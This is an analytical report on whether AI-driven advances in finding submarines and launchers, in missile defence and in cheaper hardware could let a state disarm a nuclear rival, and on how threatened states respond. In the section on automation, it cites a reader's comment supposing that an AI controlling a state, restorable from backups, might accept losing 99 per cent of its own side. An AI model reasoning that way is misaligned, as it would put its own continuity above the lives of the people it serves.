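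Supporters think critics underrate how much has changed since the 1980s. The Atlantic Council argues that cheaper launches, better sensors and AI have made a layered defence achievable. CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America* calls the case for the programme strong but says the administration has largely failed to make it. Several layers would stop more warheads than one. If three layers each stopped 70 per cent of the warheads that reached them, fewer than 3 per cent would get through. This calculation assumes the layers fail independently, and a space layer that decoys can fool may stop far fewer than 70 per cent.

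### The cost of one more missile

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, made it a test for missile defence in 1985. He argued that adding defences had to cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome them.

Orbital interceptors would cost far more to add than the missiles they are meant to stop. The American Physical Society estimates that North Korea could add a missile to a salvo for about $20 million, while the United States would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match it. The estimate uses 2012 prices for space hardware, but even if interceptors became ten times cheaper, the ratio would still be about 100 to 1.

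Ground-based interceptors do better. They cost about $70 million each, so firing four at one warhead costs $280 million, 14 times the price of the missile. Decoys raise the ratio further, because each convincing balloon could use up another $280 million of interceptors.

A first strike changes the calculation in the attacker's favour. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of a rival's missiles, the rival has to spend $400 million on 20 missiles to have one more survive, while the attacker would spend $280 million on four ground-based interceptors to stop it. For orbital interceptors, the ratio would fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 50 to 1. These figures exclude the attacker's cost of destroying the other 19 missiles. They also apply only if the rival keeps building missiles that are easy to destroy, when it could buy submarines, mobile launchers or better decoys instead.

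### What AI could improve

Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, co-chaired the American Physical Society's study. Of the difficulties the study identifies, AI might reduce the problems of information but could not reduce the limits set by speed, distance and orbits.

Picking out the warheads depends on combining information from different sensors. The current system has little ability to combine data from its radars with data from the kill vehicle's infrared sensor, and AI could be very good at that. In the example of 50 warheads, 200 decoys and 100 interceptors, suppose software could rule out 90 per cent of the decoys while wrongly ruling out only 5 per cent of the warheads. The number of warheads getting through would fall from 39 to about 18. But if the retaliating state released ten times as many decoys, the number would go back up to 39.

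Software would also have little data for distinguishing warheads from decoys. The kill vehicle first detects the objects about a minute before impact, and they appear as points of light until the last few seconds. If a balloon hides the warhead and the other balloons have the same temperature and motion, the sensor may record no difference for AI to find. As with disguised launchers, training examples would be scarce, because a state can test such balloons indoors. The state could also use AI to design the balloons.

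Rahman (2025) concludes from statistical comparisons that AI makes missile defences better at detecting and intercepting missiles. This is plausible for targets that defences face often, such as short-range rockets. But nobody has data from a nuclear attack with realistic decoys, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how AI would perform in one.

Better tracking could also allow the same number of interceptors to engage more warheads. Defenders who can tell whether their first shot hit can fire again only if it missed. With a 55 per cent hit rate and up to four shots per warhead, they would use an average of 1.7 interceptors per warhead instead of four, and the 44 American interceptors could engage about 25 warheads instead of 11. The United States has never tested its system this way, and it would need sensors that can confirm that an interceptor destroyed a warhead rather than a decoy.

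AI could save time for orbital interceptors. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) argues that a defence with about three minutes to decide and intercept would probably need AI. By the American Physical Society's figures, removing a 30-second human decision would cut the interceptors needed against one Hwasong-18 from 3,600 to 1,600. Without that decision, however, software could start firing over Russian or Chinese territory before anyone had checked whether the launch was a missile or a satellite.

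AI could do little about the remaining 1,600. An interceptor still has to cross hundreds of kilometres in about two minutes. A faster one could reach further but would need more fuel. An earlier study by the society found that a speed of about 4 kilometres a second minimised the total weight in orbit.

Cheaper design and manufacture might matter more than better software. If AI cut the cost of each orbital interceptor by 90 per cent, the budget office's 7,800 interceptors would cost roughly $75 billion over 20 years, which the United States could easily afford. But they would still stop only ten missiles at a time. Stopping 100 would take about ten times as many interceptors and cost about as much as the office's original estimate for 7,800. Some people argue, however, that AI could make defence cheaper than attack.

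### Ways around missile defence

A state that fears missile defence can also use weapons that the interceptors cannot reach. President Putin unveiled several in 2018. One was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, often called a torpedo, that would carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. Another was Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range. In October 2025 Putin announced successful tests of both.

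Poseidon travels underwater, so no missile interceptor could stop it. At 100 kilometres an hour it would take almost three days to travel 7,000 kilometres, but retaliation does not have to be quick. It is vulnerable to a first strike, because an attacker could destroy the submarines that carry it in port or hunt them at sea like any others. The drone would also be noisy at high speed, although the defending navy would need something fast enough to catch it.

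Cruise missiles fly through the atmosphere, often close to the ground, so interceptors built to hit warheads in space cannot reach them. A radar on a 20-metre mast cannot detect a missile flying at 50 metres until it is less than 50 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile would arrive about three minutes later. Radars on aircraft can detect cruise missiles from much further away, and ordinary fighters can shoot them down. None of the roughly 30 that Iran fired at Israel in April 2024 reached its target. But a country the size of the United States would have to watch thousands of kilometres of coast.

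Some rocket-launched weapons avoid the usual path. Hypersonic gliders separate from their rockets and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, too low for interceptors designed to work in space. China reportedly tested a glider in 2021 that first travelled along an orbital path, which could let it approach the United States from the south, away from the main American radars. An orbital interceptor might still hit the rocket while its engines are burning. A ship near the coast could fire short-range missiles that arrive within minutes.

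A state could also smuggle a nuclear weapon into a rival's territory, for example in a shipping container. Radiation detectors might miss a well-shielded bomb, and better missile defences would not stop it. But a bomb hidden in advance deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, and a rival that knows will search for the bomb and may treat the smuggling as an act of war if it finds it. The government would have to trust a few agents abroad with a weapon it could no longer guard. If it waited until after a first strike to smuggle the bomb in, it would need a surviving warhead, a way to move it and people willing to carry it. Even so, the attacker would find it hard to rule out retaliation through any port, possibly months later.

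## Whether a large lead in AI could outrun countermeasures

Finding submarines and launchers, delaying the order to retaliate, and intercepting missiles would each be insufficient alone, but each can make up for failures in the others. The strongest case for nuclear primacy through AI is that a state with a large lead could develop all three capabilities at the same time, before its rival could respond.

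### Pimpale's case for a breakout

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that deterrence has lasted because disarming a rival is too expensive, not physically impossible. He expects AI to take over most of the intellectual labour in aerospace, including design, software, systems integration and regulatory paperwork. Engineers would still run experiments and meet people in person, but each could do the work of many. By the mid-2030s this could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, even without better robots.

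The leading state could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar and laser satellites would look for submarines, and underwater drones would follow them. The radar satellites would also search for mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike. The rival could build more missiles, but Pimpale thinks each one would cost more to build than to defeat.

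In his longer essay, Pimpale estimates that a breakout would take two to five years once a state had a sufficient lead. Two years is hard to reconcile with his estimate that the missile defences alone would take three to five years to build. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt a breakout, and treats Russia only as a possible target because it has no comparable AI industry.

### What a tenfold fall in cost would take

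Suppose AI can do the work behind a share, a, of a product's cost, and makes that work k times cheaper. The fraction of the original cost that remains is

C = (1 − a) + a/k

For C to fall to 0.1, a must be at least 90 per cent, even if AI does its share of the work at no cost. If AI makes its share 20 times cheaper, a must be about 95 per cent, and if it makes it only ten times cheaper, AI must do all the work.

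Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies. His figures match Firefly Aerospace's 2025 results in its *Form 8-K* (2026) and Rocket Lab's 2024 figures on edgar.tools, a database of company filings. The table adds Rocket Lab's 2025 figures and shows how far total costs would fall if research, development and administration became free.

| | Firefly, 2025 | Rocket Lab, 2024 | Rocket Lab, 2025 |
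|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sales | 31% | 51% | 48% |
| Research and development | 48% | 28% | 33% |
| Sales and administration | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Fall in total cost if the last two were free | 3.3-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.1-fold |

To reach a tenfold fall, Firefly would also have to cut its cost of sales by two-thirds, and Rocket Lab by about 80 per cent. Some of that cost is engineering, but much is welding, assembly, launch operations and materials.

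Research and development also requires a lot of hardware. Firefly Aerospace reports spending $291 million on research and administration, including $122 million on employee compensation and $77 million on materials and consumables. If AI had replaced all of those employees, and the contractors who cost another $16 million, Firefly's total costs would have fallen by only about a third.

Pimpale reasonably replies that the price of the materials and parts a company buys includes its suppliers' intellectual labour. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price pays for research and testing, spread over very few sales. Defence products carry further costs for documentation and staff with security clearances. Savings could therefore build up through the whole supply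 chain, but only if the suppliers automate too.

Mass production also weakens the argument, because it spreads the cost of design over more units. If an interceptor costs $1 billion to design, free design would save $10 million on each one in a batch of 100, but only $10,000 on each one in a batch of 100,000, which would barely change the price. Most of the remaining cost would be materials, factory work and testing. AI could reduce those costs by finding simpler designs or better ways to run a factory.

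The cost of silos can limit how much AI saves on ground-based interceptors. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could already build an interceptor for about a quarter of the current $70 million, and that AI could bring the price down to $3 million. But each interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. The combined cost would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold reduction. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors to spread the cost of a silo across them.

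A tenfold fall is possible, especially if AI, mass production and less wasteful military purchasing all contribute. The two companies' accounts do not show that automating intellectual labour would be enough.

### When an interceptor costs less than a missile

Pimpale illustrates how AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio, using a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, building more interceptors becomes the better investment. But the example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

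More realistic prices give a mixed result. The table uses the American Physical Society's figures of $20 million for an added missile and 1,000 orbital interceptors for each missile. It assumes the attacker fires four ground-based interceptors at each missile's single warhead. It leaves out decoys, interceptor silos and the cost of the first strike.

| Attacker's cost for each dollar the rival spends on missiles | Ground-based | Orbital |
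|---|---|---|
| Current prices, no first strike | $14 | $1,000 |
| After a first strike that destroys 95% of the missiles | $0.70 | $50 |
| The same strike, with interceptors ten times cheaper | $0.07 | $5 |
| Interceptors ten times cheaper, but all the new missiles survive | $1.40 | $100 |

Destroying 95 per cent of the missiles first improves the attacker's ratio 20-fold, twice as much as making interceptors ten times cheaper. The ratio therefore depends at least as much on finding submarines and launchers as on the price of interceptors. Orbital interceptors still cost more than the missiles in every row.

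A rich state might still pay. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half to build them and half to launch them. This assumes that launch prices fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100, and that each interceptor costs $100,000 to build. The Congressional Budget Office puts the price of each interceptor at $22 million, 220 times as much.

If AI cut the budget office's price to a tenth, 100,000 interceptors would cost $220 billion. Replacing them every five years would cost about $44 billion a year, or roughly 5 per cent of American defence spending. The United States could probably afford the constellation even if Pimpale's price is more than 20 times too low. By the American Physical Society's minimum figures, the constellation could engage about 60 fast-burning missiles launched together if it fired automatically, or fewer than 30 if people took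 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. That might be enough to counter the missiles from one submarine, but not hundreds launched from silos.

### AI's pace in software and hardware

AI's progress in software is already ahead of Pimpale's schedule. His longer essay cites an estimate that the models of early 2026 could complete one-hour programming tasks with 80 per cent reliability, and expects models to handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. By December 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

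AI is also becoming useful in the sciences that weapons research draws on. Pimpale notes that it has already made discoveries in mathematics and physics. Hardware design has been harder for AI. His longer essay describes the models of early 2026 as poor at reasoning about physical objects. He attributes this to a shortage of training data, since people seldom write such reasoning down, and expects AI companies to commission the data once the skill becomes valuable. In June 2026 he pointed out that Anthropic had already demonstrated 3D modelling at the launch of its Claude Fable 5 model.

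It is less clear how much this speeds up research as a whole. Pimpale thinks a country with stronger AI may be able to use it to develop the next models faster, so its lead could keep growing. But he writes that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments and report the results.

Rockets need a lot of physical testing. Engineers have to fly one, find out why it failed and fly another, and better software can shorten only part of that cycle.

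Pimpale considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty in missile defence. Much of the knowledge needed to run a factory comes from its workers' experience and is not written down anywhere an AI could read it.

### Build time against response time

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage and how fast a threatened state adapts. If N is the time before the rival notices a new system, R is the time it then needs to respond, and B is the time the attacker needs to build the system, the attacker has a window of

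W = N + R − B

Suppose an attacker needs ten years to build a satellite network: four for design, three for testing and three for production. The rival notices after six months and needs three more years to build countermeasures. If AI makes only the design ten times faster, the network still takes 6.4 years, and the rival finishes almost three years before the attacker. If AI makes every stage ten times faster, the network takes one year, and the attacker has two and a half years before the countermeasures are ready.

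The time rivals would take to notice a project varies greatly. Winter-Levy points out that a state could use better software on intelligence it already collects without its rivals noticing. A huge network of underwater sensors or a new missile defence would be hard to miss. The most dangerous breakthrough may therefore be a program that makes sense of old sonar recordings and satellite images, because it could go unnoticed for a very long time and take almost no time to build. But such a program would be limited to what the existing sensors had recorded.

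R can also be short. Pimpale estimates that within weeks or months, a state could cover remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh and fabric that hide launchers from radar and cameras. The attacker might then use satellites to detect engine exhaust leaking through the fabric, and the defender might respond by sealing the tunnels or switching to electric launchers. Each round costs the defender more, and Pimpale expects the side with better AI to move faster through the later rounds. But the attacker has to stay ahead in every round, since the defender needs only one working countermeasure on the day of the attack.

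The largest difficulty for Pimpale's plan is that the first strike works best as a surprise, but the missile defence could not be deployed in secret. If each of 100,000 interceptors weighed a tonne, as he assumes, launching them with rockets that carry 100 tonnes would take 1,000 flights. A rival that watched these launches for several years could keep more submarines at sea and its launchers permanently dispersed. Pimpale recognises that the interceptors would be impossible to disguise, and relies on the leader's faster research to overcome the rival's response.

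### Which rivals could keep up

Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the opposing view in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, reprinted as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). They expect deterrence to survive because an attacker must solve every problem at once, while the defender only has to make the attacker doubt that a strike would work, often with cheap measures such as nets, decoys and faster launchers. A state with very powerful AI would still have to integrate it into a large military bureaucracy and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming its rival. They make an exception for a sudden leap in AI, perhaps after AI research became fully automated, and think governments should watch for one.

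Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure that a large lead in AI could outrun countermeasures. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They think nuclear arsenals might resist AGI partly because the weapons are so primitive. The first bombs, for example, contained no computers. Goldstein and Salib also expect threatened states to protect their arsenals, by dangerous means if necessary.

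Their most useful point is that a lead in AI could matter a great deal even if every nuclear arsenal survived. Nuclear powers do not normally threaten nuclear war over conflicts in third countries, so a state with much better conventional weapons could win those conflicts. They think a United States that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but probably could not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

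*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that China would probably keep its deterrent against the United States because it has its own AI industry. Doubt about a first strike would give China time to improve its protection, which would in turn give it more time. The essay argues that Russia could not make good use of the time because, although it has many more warheads, it has almost no ability to compete in AI, and that smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm.

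| | Lead in AI | Factories | Testing | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale | Large and growing | Much cheaper, but mass production is uncertain | Coordinating the strike may be too hard | Too slow once the gap is wide |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Probably gradual | Defences take years to build | No full rehearsal is possible | Cheap measures keep the attacker in doubt |
| Goldstein and Salib | One state reaches AGI first | Little discussed | Little discussed | Effective, but raises the risk of accidents |
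| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Possibly decades of technology | Too slow to overtake China | Too uncertain to justify a first strike | Works for states with their own AI |

The prediction about China is the best supported. Pimpale puts the American lead at about seven months, and in December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were still only months behind the leading American ones. A rival that gets the same tools seven months later can still use them for most of a four-year construction project. Pimpale thinks the gap could widen if governments stop AI secrets from leaking between companies and if AI speeds up its own development. Both are possible, but his plan requires the gap to grow from months to years.

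The prediction about Russia mixes two dangers. One is a disarming strike. Russia could still use nets, decoys and protected waters against it without advanced AI. The other is that Russia's economy falls so far behind that the state collapses, as the Soviet Union did. North Korea is a strong counterexample. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet still struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes.

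An attacker might also have to disarm more than one state. Pimpale points out that Britain and France have promised to defend the United States, so China would have to consider their submarines as well.

### Five submarines and a missile defence

Suppose an attacker has destroyed all of a rival's silos, launchers and bombers, leaving only five submarines with 80 warheads each. The attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each submarine before it fires, and its defences stop 90 per cent of any warheads launched. These are far better odds than any state has now.

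On average, half a submarine survives, 40 warheads are launched and four arrive. An adviser could truthfully tell a leader that the plan would eliminate 99 per cent of the 400 warheads. But the possible outcomes differ greatly from this average.

| Submarines that survive | Chance | Warheads launched | Average number that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 33% | 80 | 8 |
| Two | 7% | 160 | 16 |
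| Three or more | about 1% | 240 or more | 24 or more |

The attacker will usually suffer either no retaliation or at least about twice the average amount. At least one submarine survives in 41 per cent of cases, and in those cases about ten warheads arrive on average.

The missile defence saves many lives in those cases, but it hardly improves the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation altogether. If one submarine launches 80 warheads and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping them all is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. To have even a 50 per cent chance of stopping them all, the defence would need a 99.1 per cent chance of stopping each one. It would do better to hit the missiles before they release their warheads. If the 80 warheads were on 20 missiles, the defence would stop all 20 about 12 per cent of the time at the same 90 per cent rate, but the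 attacker's overall chance of escaping retaliation would rise only from 59 to 63 per cent.

Improving the search for submarines helps the attacker much more. If the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all five 95 per cent of the time.

The example assumes that the five attempts are independent. If they all relied on one AI system that either worked or failed, the attacker would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying every submarine and a 10 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of warheads arriving would still be four, but about 40 would arrive if the system failed. A leader who most wanted to avoid any retaliation would prefer to rely on the single system, while one who most wanted to avoid the worst outcome would prefer independent attempts.

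### Trusting a plan that nobody can test

Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had overcome every countermeasure, including any that China had never used. He would then have to order the launch of hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

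Analysts could test some parts of the plan, for example by recording where the software places each rival submarine and then sending an attack submarine to check. But to be 95 per cent confident that the software fails less than 1 per cent of the time, they would need about 300 successes in a row. For a failure rate below 10 per cent, 29 would be enough. The checks might also reveal to the rival that someone was tracking its submarines.

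Even a long record of success in peacetime would not show how the software would perform against new decoys or jamming in a war. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine". If he is right, the attacker's sensors and the rival's decoys could both improve while the attacker's confidence stayed the same.

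Leaders have also held back when they had a large advantage. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union after 1945. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' wish not to start another war and their belief that the public would not tolerate such an attack. The precedent is weakened because the small American stockpile and the strength of the Soviet army were also reasons to hold back.

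The leaders most likely to trust an untested plan may be those who think waiting is more dangerous. A president who believed that a rival was about to attack, or would soon gain primacy itself, might accept odds of 59 per cent, which he would otherwise reject. A state could also announce its new capabilities and hope that its rival gave in without a fight. Pimpale considers this the less bloody option, but it warns the rival and gives it a reason to prepare.

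### Automation and the fear of retaliation

A reader's comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that AI could make an attacker care less about retaliation. A destroyed AI system can be restored from a backup, so an AI that controlled a state might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. The essay's author replies that human governments could also come to care somewhat less about retaliation. Once machines ran the economy and the armed forces, a government would depend less on its citizens, and leaders in safe bunkers might take greater risks with everyone else's lives.

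In the attacker's calculation, this would lower D, the damage from a failed strike. With a 59 per cent chance of success and no other losses, an attacker needs a prize worth about 694 if D is 1,000, but only about 69 if D is 100. A change of that size could matter as much as a major advance in finding submarines.

However, automation removes only one reason for protecting people. Leaders may also care about their citizens, their families and their own place in history, and many need public support to stay in power. According to the essay, a democratic United States would attack China only if it were almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. The essay predicts that automation will encourage reckless bargaining more than deliberate nuclear war.

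For the next decade or so, automation could even make a state easier to hurt. Pimpale describes data centres as relatively soft targets, and the factories that make advanced chips are few and depend on suppliers in several countries. Backups of an AI system are little use without working computers and electricity. A state would become less sensitive to retaliation only after it had spread its computers, power stations and factories too widely for ten nuclear explosions to stop them.

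## How states respond when their deterrent is threatened

A government that fears a rival will one day be able to disarm it has to act before it knows whether the rival will succeed. The Soviet Union, China and Russia have all had this fear and responded mainly by building weapons. Their behaviour is the best evidence of how states might respond to a rival's large lead in AI, although none of them faced a rival whose technology was improving as fast as AI is now.

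### The Soviet build-up after 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen ICBMs. In the talks that followed, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly warned the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. By 1970 the Soviet Union had about 1,300 ICBMs, more than the United States, which had 1,054.

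The Cuban missile crisis was only one cause of the Soviet missile build-up. Soviet leaders had approved some of the missiles before 1962, and the United States was deploying hundreds of its own, which would have worried them even without the crisis. The build-up was very expensive. By the 1970s, Western estimates put Soviet military spending at more than a tenth of the economy.

This took about eight years, during much of which the Soviet Union remained vulnerable. The United States did not attack, but it began putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, and by the late 1970s its large, accurate force had led Americans to fear a "window of vulnerability".

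### China's expansion and its causes

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, fewer than half of them on missiles that could reach the American mainland. It now has about 620. Since 2020 it has built 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs in three desert fields, and it is adding 30 for older liquid-fuelled missiles. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 Chinese ICBM launchers in all, but think only a little over 300 may have missiles assigned to them.

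It is unclear how fast China's arsenal is growing. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that warhead production slowed in 2024 but still projects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) cites an estimate that China added only about 20 in 2025. China would have to add 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030.

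American forecasts of China's nuclear stockpile have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon counted only a little over 200 that year. The Pentagon then predicted that the stockpile would double within a decade, but by the Pentagon's own count the stockpile roughly tripled in four years.

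Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China mainly wants its weapons to survive an American first strike and get through American missile defences. Some American officials think it instead wants parity with the United States or a force for coercing its neighbours. In Zhang's account, Chinese leaders have always sized their force against their main adversary. In the 1980s they stopped building once they could retaliate against Soviet cities, although they had almost no ability to strike the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main threat, and they set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016.

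The location of the silos supports Zhang's view, since they are deep inside China, out of reach of American conventional cruise missiles. Parity is also a long way off, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. But the Pentagon thinks China is probably developing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. Such weapons are more useful for limited strikes on military targets than for retaliation against cities. Fear of disarmament therefore explains the hundreds of silos well, but probably not every new weapon.

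### China's move towards launch on warning

China is also preparing to fire more quickly. The Pentagon says China is working on an "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese term for launch on warning. In December 2024 Chinese crews fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to do in such a counterstrike. In a 2021 exercise, instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation.

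Kristensen and colleagues think this evidence is ambiguous, because China could want the same skills to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis. China's official policy is to keep its forces at a "moderate" level of alert and raise that level when a nuclear threat appears. Launch on warning would also require warheads to be on the missiles. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. They also doubt that President Xi Jinping would normally hand warheads to the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, after its corruption scandal. The scandal removed the force's commanders and reportedly left some silos with lids that did not work properly.

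### Russia's new delivery systems

Russia already had enough warheads, so it developed new ways to deliver them. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones such as Poseidon, hypersonic gliders and a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. When President Putin unveiled several of these in 2018, he presented them as a response to the US withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

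Russia's new weapons took a long time to develop. In December 2019 Russia announced that its first gliders were in service, and it successfully tested its nuclear-powered cruise missile 23 years after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Development was also dangerous. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian test site killed at least five specialists, and American officials linked it to the cruise missile.

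American defences could have stopped only a tiny share of a Russian attack during those years. Russia was preparing for what the United States might build later, and by Zhang's account China was too. If this pattern holds, AI could provoke a build-up long before it can find a submarine. Pimpale likewise expects rivals to react before the leading state finishes building anything.

### The options and their dangers

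The table roughly compares what a threatened state could do. Such a state could in principle also disarm, but none of these three governments did.

| Response | Cost | Time needed | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | High | Years | The rival builds more as well |
| Better hiding | Low for nets and decoys, high for submarines | Weeks to years | Small, unless dispersal looks like preparation for war |
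| Higher alert | Moderate, but tires crews and wears out equipment | Hours or days | Accidents, and alarm on the other side |
| Launch on warning | High without existing satellites and radars | Years to build | War over a false alarm |
| Automated retaliation | Fairly low | Months or years | War through a software error |
| Sabotage of the rival's AI | Low for cyberattacks | Days to months | Retaliation |
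| Preventive attack | Possibly the state's own destruction | Immediate | Nuclear war |
| Negotiated limits | Giving up some weapons or research | Years | Undetected cheating |

Better hiding is the safest of these responses because it protects the weapons without requiring anyone to fire them sooner. Even the United States may need more of it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that recommends American mobile launchers in case AI and new sensors expose submarines. The Pentagon says China is probably developing jammers against radar satellites.

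A state can raise its nuclear alert level quickly, but doing so can frighten both sides. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mainly information that confirmed their suspicions. Its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO nuclear exercise.

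That September, a partly automated Soviet warning system had falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error, partly because of how likely he thought an attack was. Suppose a system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm is about 1,000 times more likely to be false than real. If the chance of attack is one in 1,000, the two are about equally likely. Leaders who believe that a rival's AI has made a first strike possible would therefore have more reason to believe a false alarm, even if their sensors were no worse.

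Some states have even less time to assess an incoming attack. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI in its own response. Even if AI sorted the data faster, 45 seconds would be too short for a leader to make a considered decision.

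### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

The usual reason to automate retaliation is to guarantee it after a first strike, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. A state might also do it to make its threats more believable, since a computer would not back down from a suicidal threat, as a leader might, unless someone had programmed it to.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin vaguely warned NATO not to attack his forces with missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one form, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

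In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public took part. Half saw the automated threat and half saw the one under Putin's control. In the third, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) saw both in random order. The table compares the two threats.

| Effect of automation | Public, first experiment | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12 points | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
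| Willingness to defy the threat | Strong opposition to defiance at 20%, compared with 11% | Support for defiance about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up 13 points | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

The second experiment had about 1,060 participants from the public and removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

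Automation made the MPs more willing to give in but, puzzlingly, didn't make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The result could also be due to chance, since only 117 people took part and the difference in the MPs' willingness to defy Russia was just 0.18 on a seven-point scale.

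Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, the share of the public who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a state that makes such threats could end up with a better-armed opponent.

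The experiments probably overstate what automation would achieve, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and its rivals would suspect a hidden off switch. The experiments also tested a threat made to protect a conquest. A state afraid of being disarmed would be trying to protect itself, so its threat may be easier to believe, even without automation.

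### Why a threatened state might act early

The leading state could try to calm its rival by promising never to use its advantage. But once it could disarm the rival, nobody could punish it for breaking that promise, and its next leader might not feel bound by the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon made it a central explanation of war in 1995. Even if two states both prefer a peaceful settlement, the declining one may fight because it expects the rising one to demand more later.

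In 1941, for example, Japan attacked the United States. An American oil embargo and naval building programme were about to make Japan's position much worse, so its leaders chose to fight a stronger country while they still had some chance.

A nuclear-armed state has a strong reason not to do the same, because its rival can still destroy it. It has more to gain from coercion, such as threatening war unless the leading state slows down or shares its technology. Let q be the chance that the leader will gain nuclear primacy and exploit it, and F the loss the threatened state would then suffer. Let s be the chance that threats now would prevent this, r the chance that they would cause a nuclear war, and D the damage from that war. Roughly, making the threats is worthwhile if

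r × D < s × q × F

If D is 1000, F is 500, q is 0.2 and s is 0.5, the threatened state gains on average by running a risk of nuclear war of up to 5 per cent. A deliberate attack would still be a terrible choice, because it would almost certainly bring retaliation.

By waiting, a state whose deterrent is threatened would learn more about whether the danger was real, but its threats would become less effective as its deterrent weakened. It therefore has a reason to act early, when it knows least about what the rival's AI can do.

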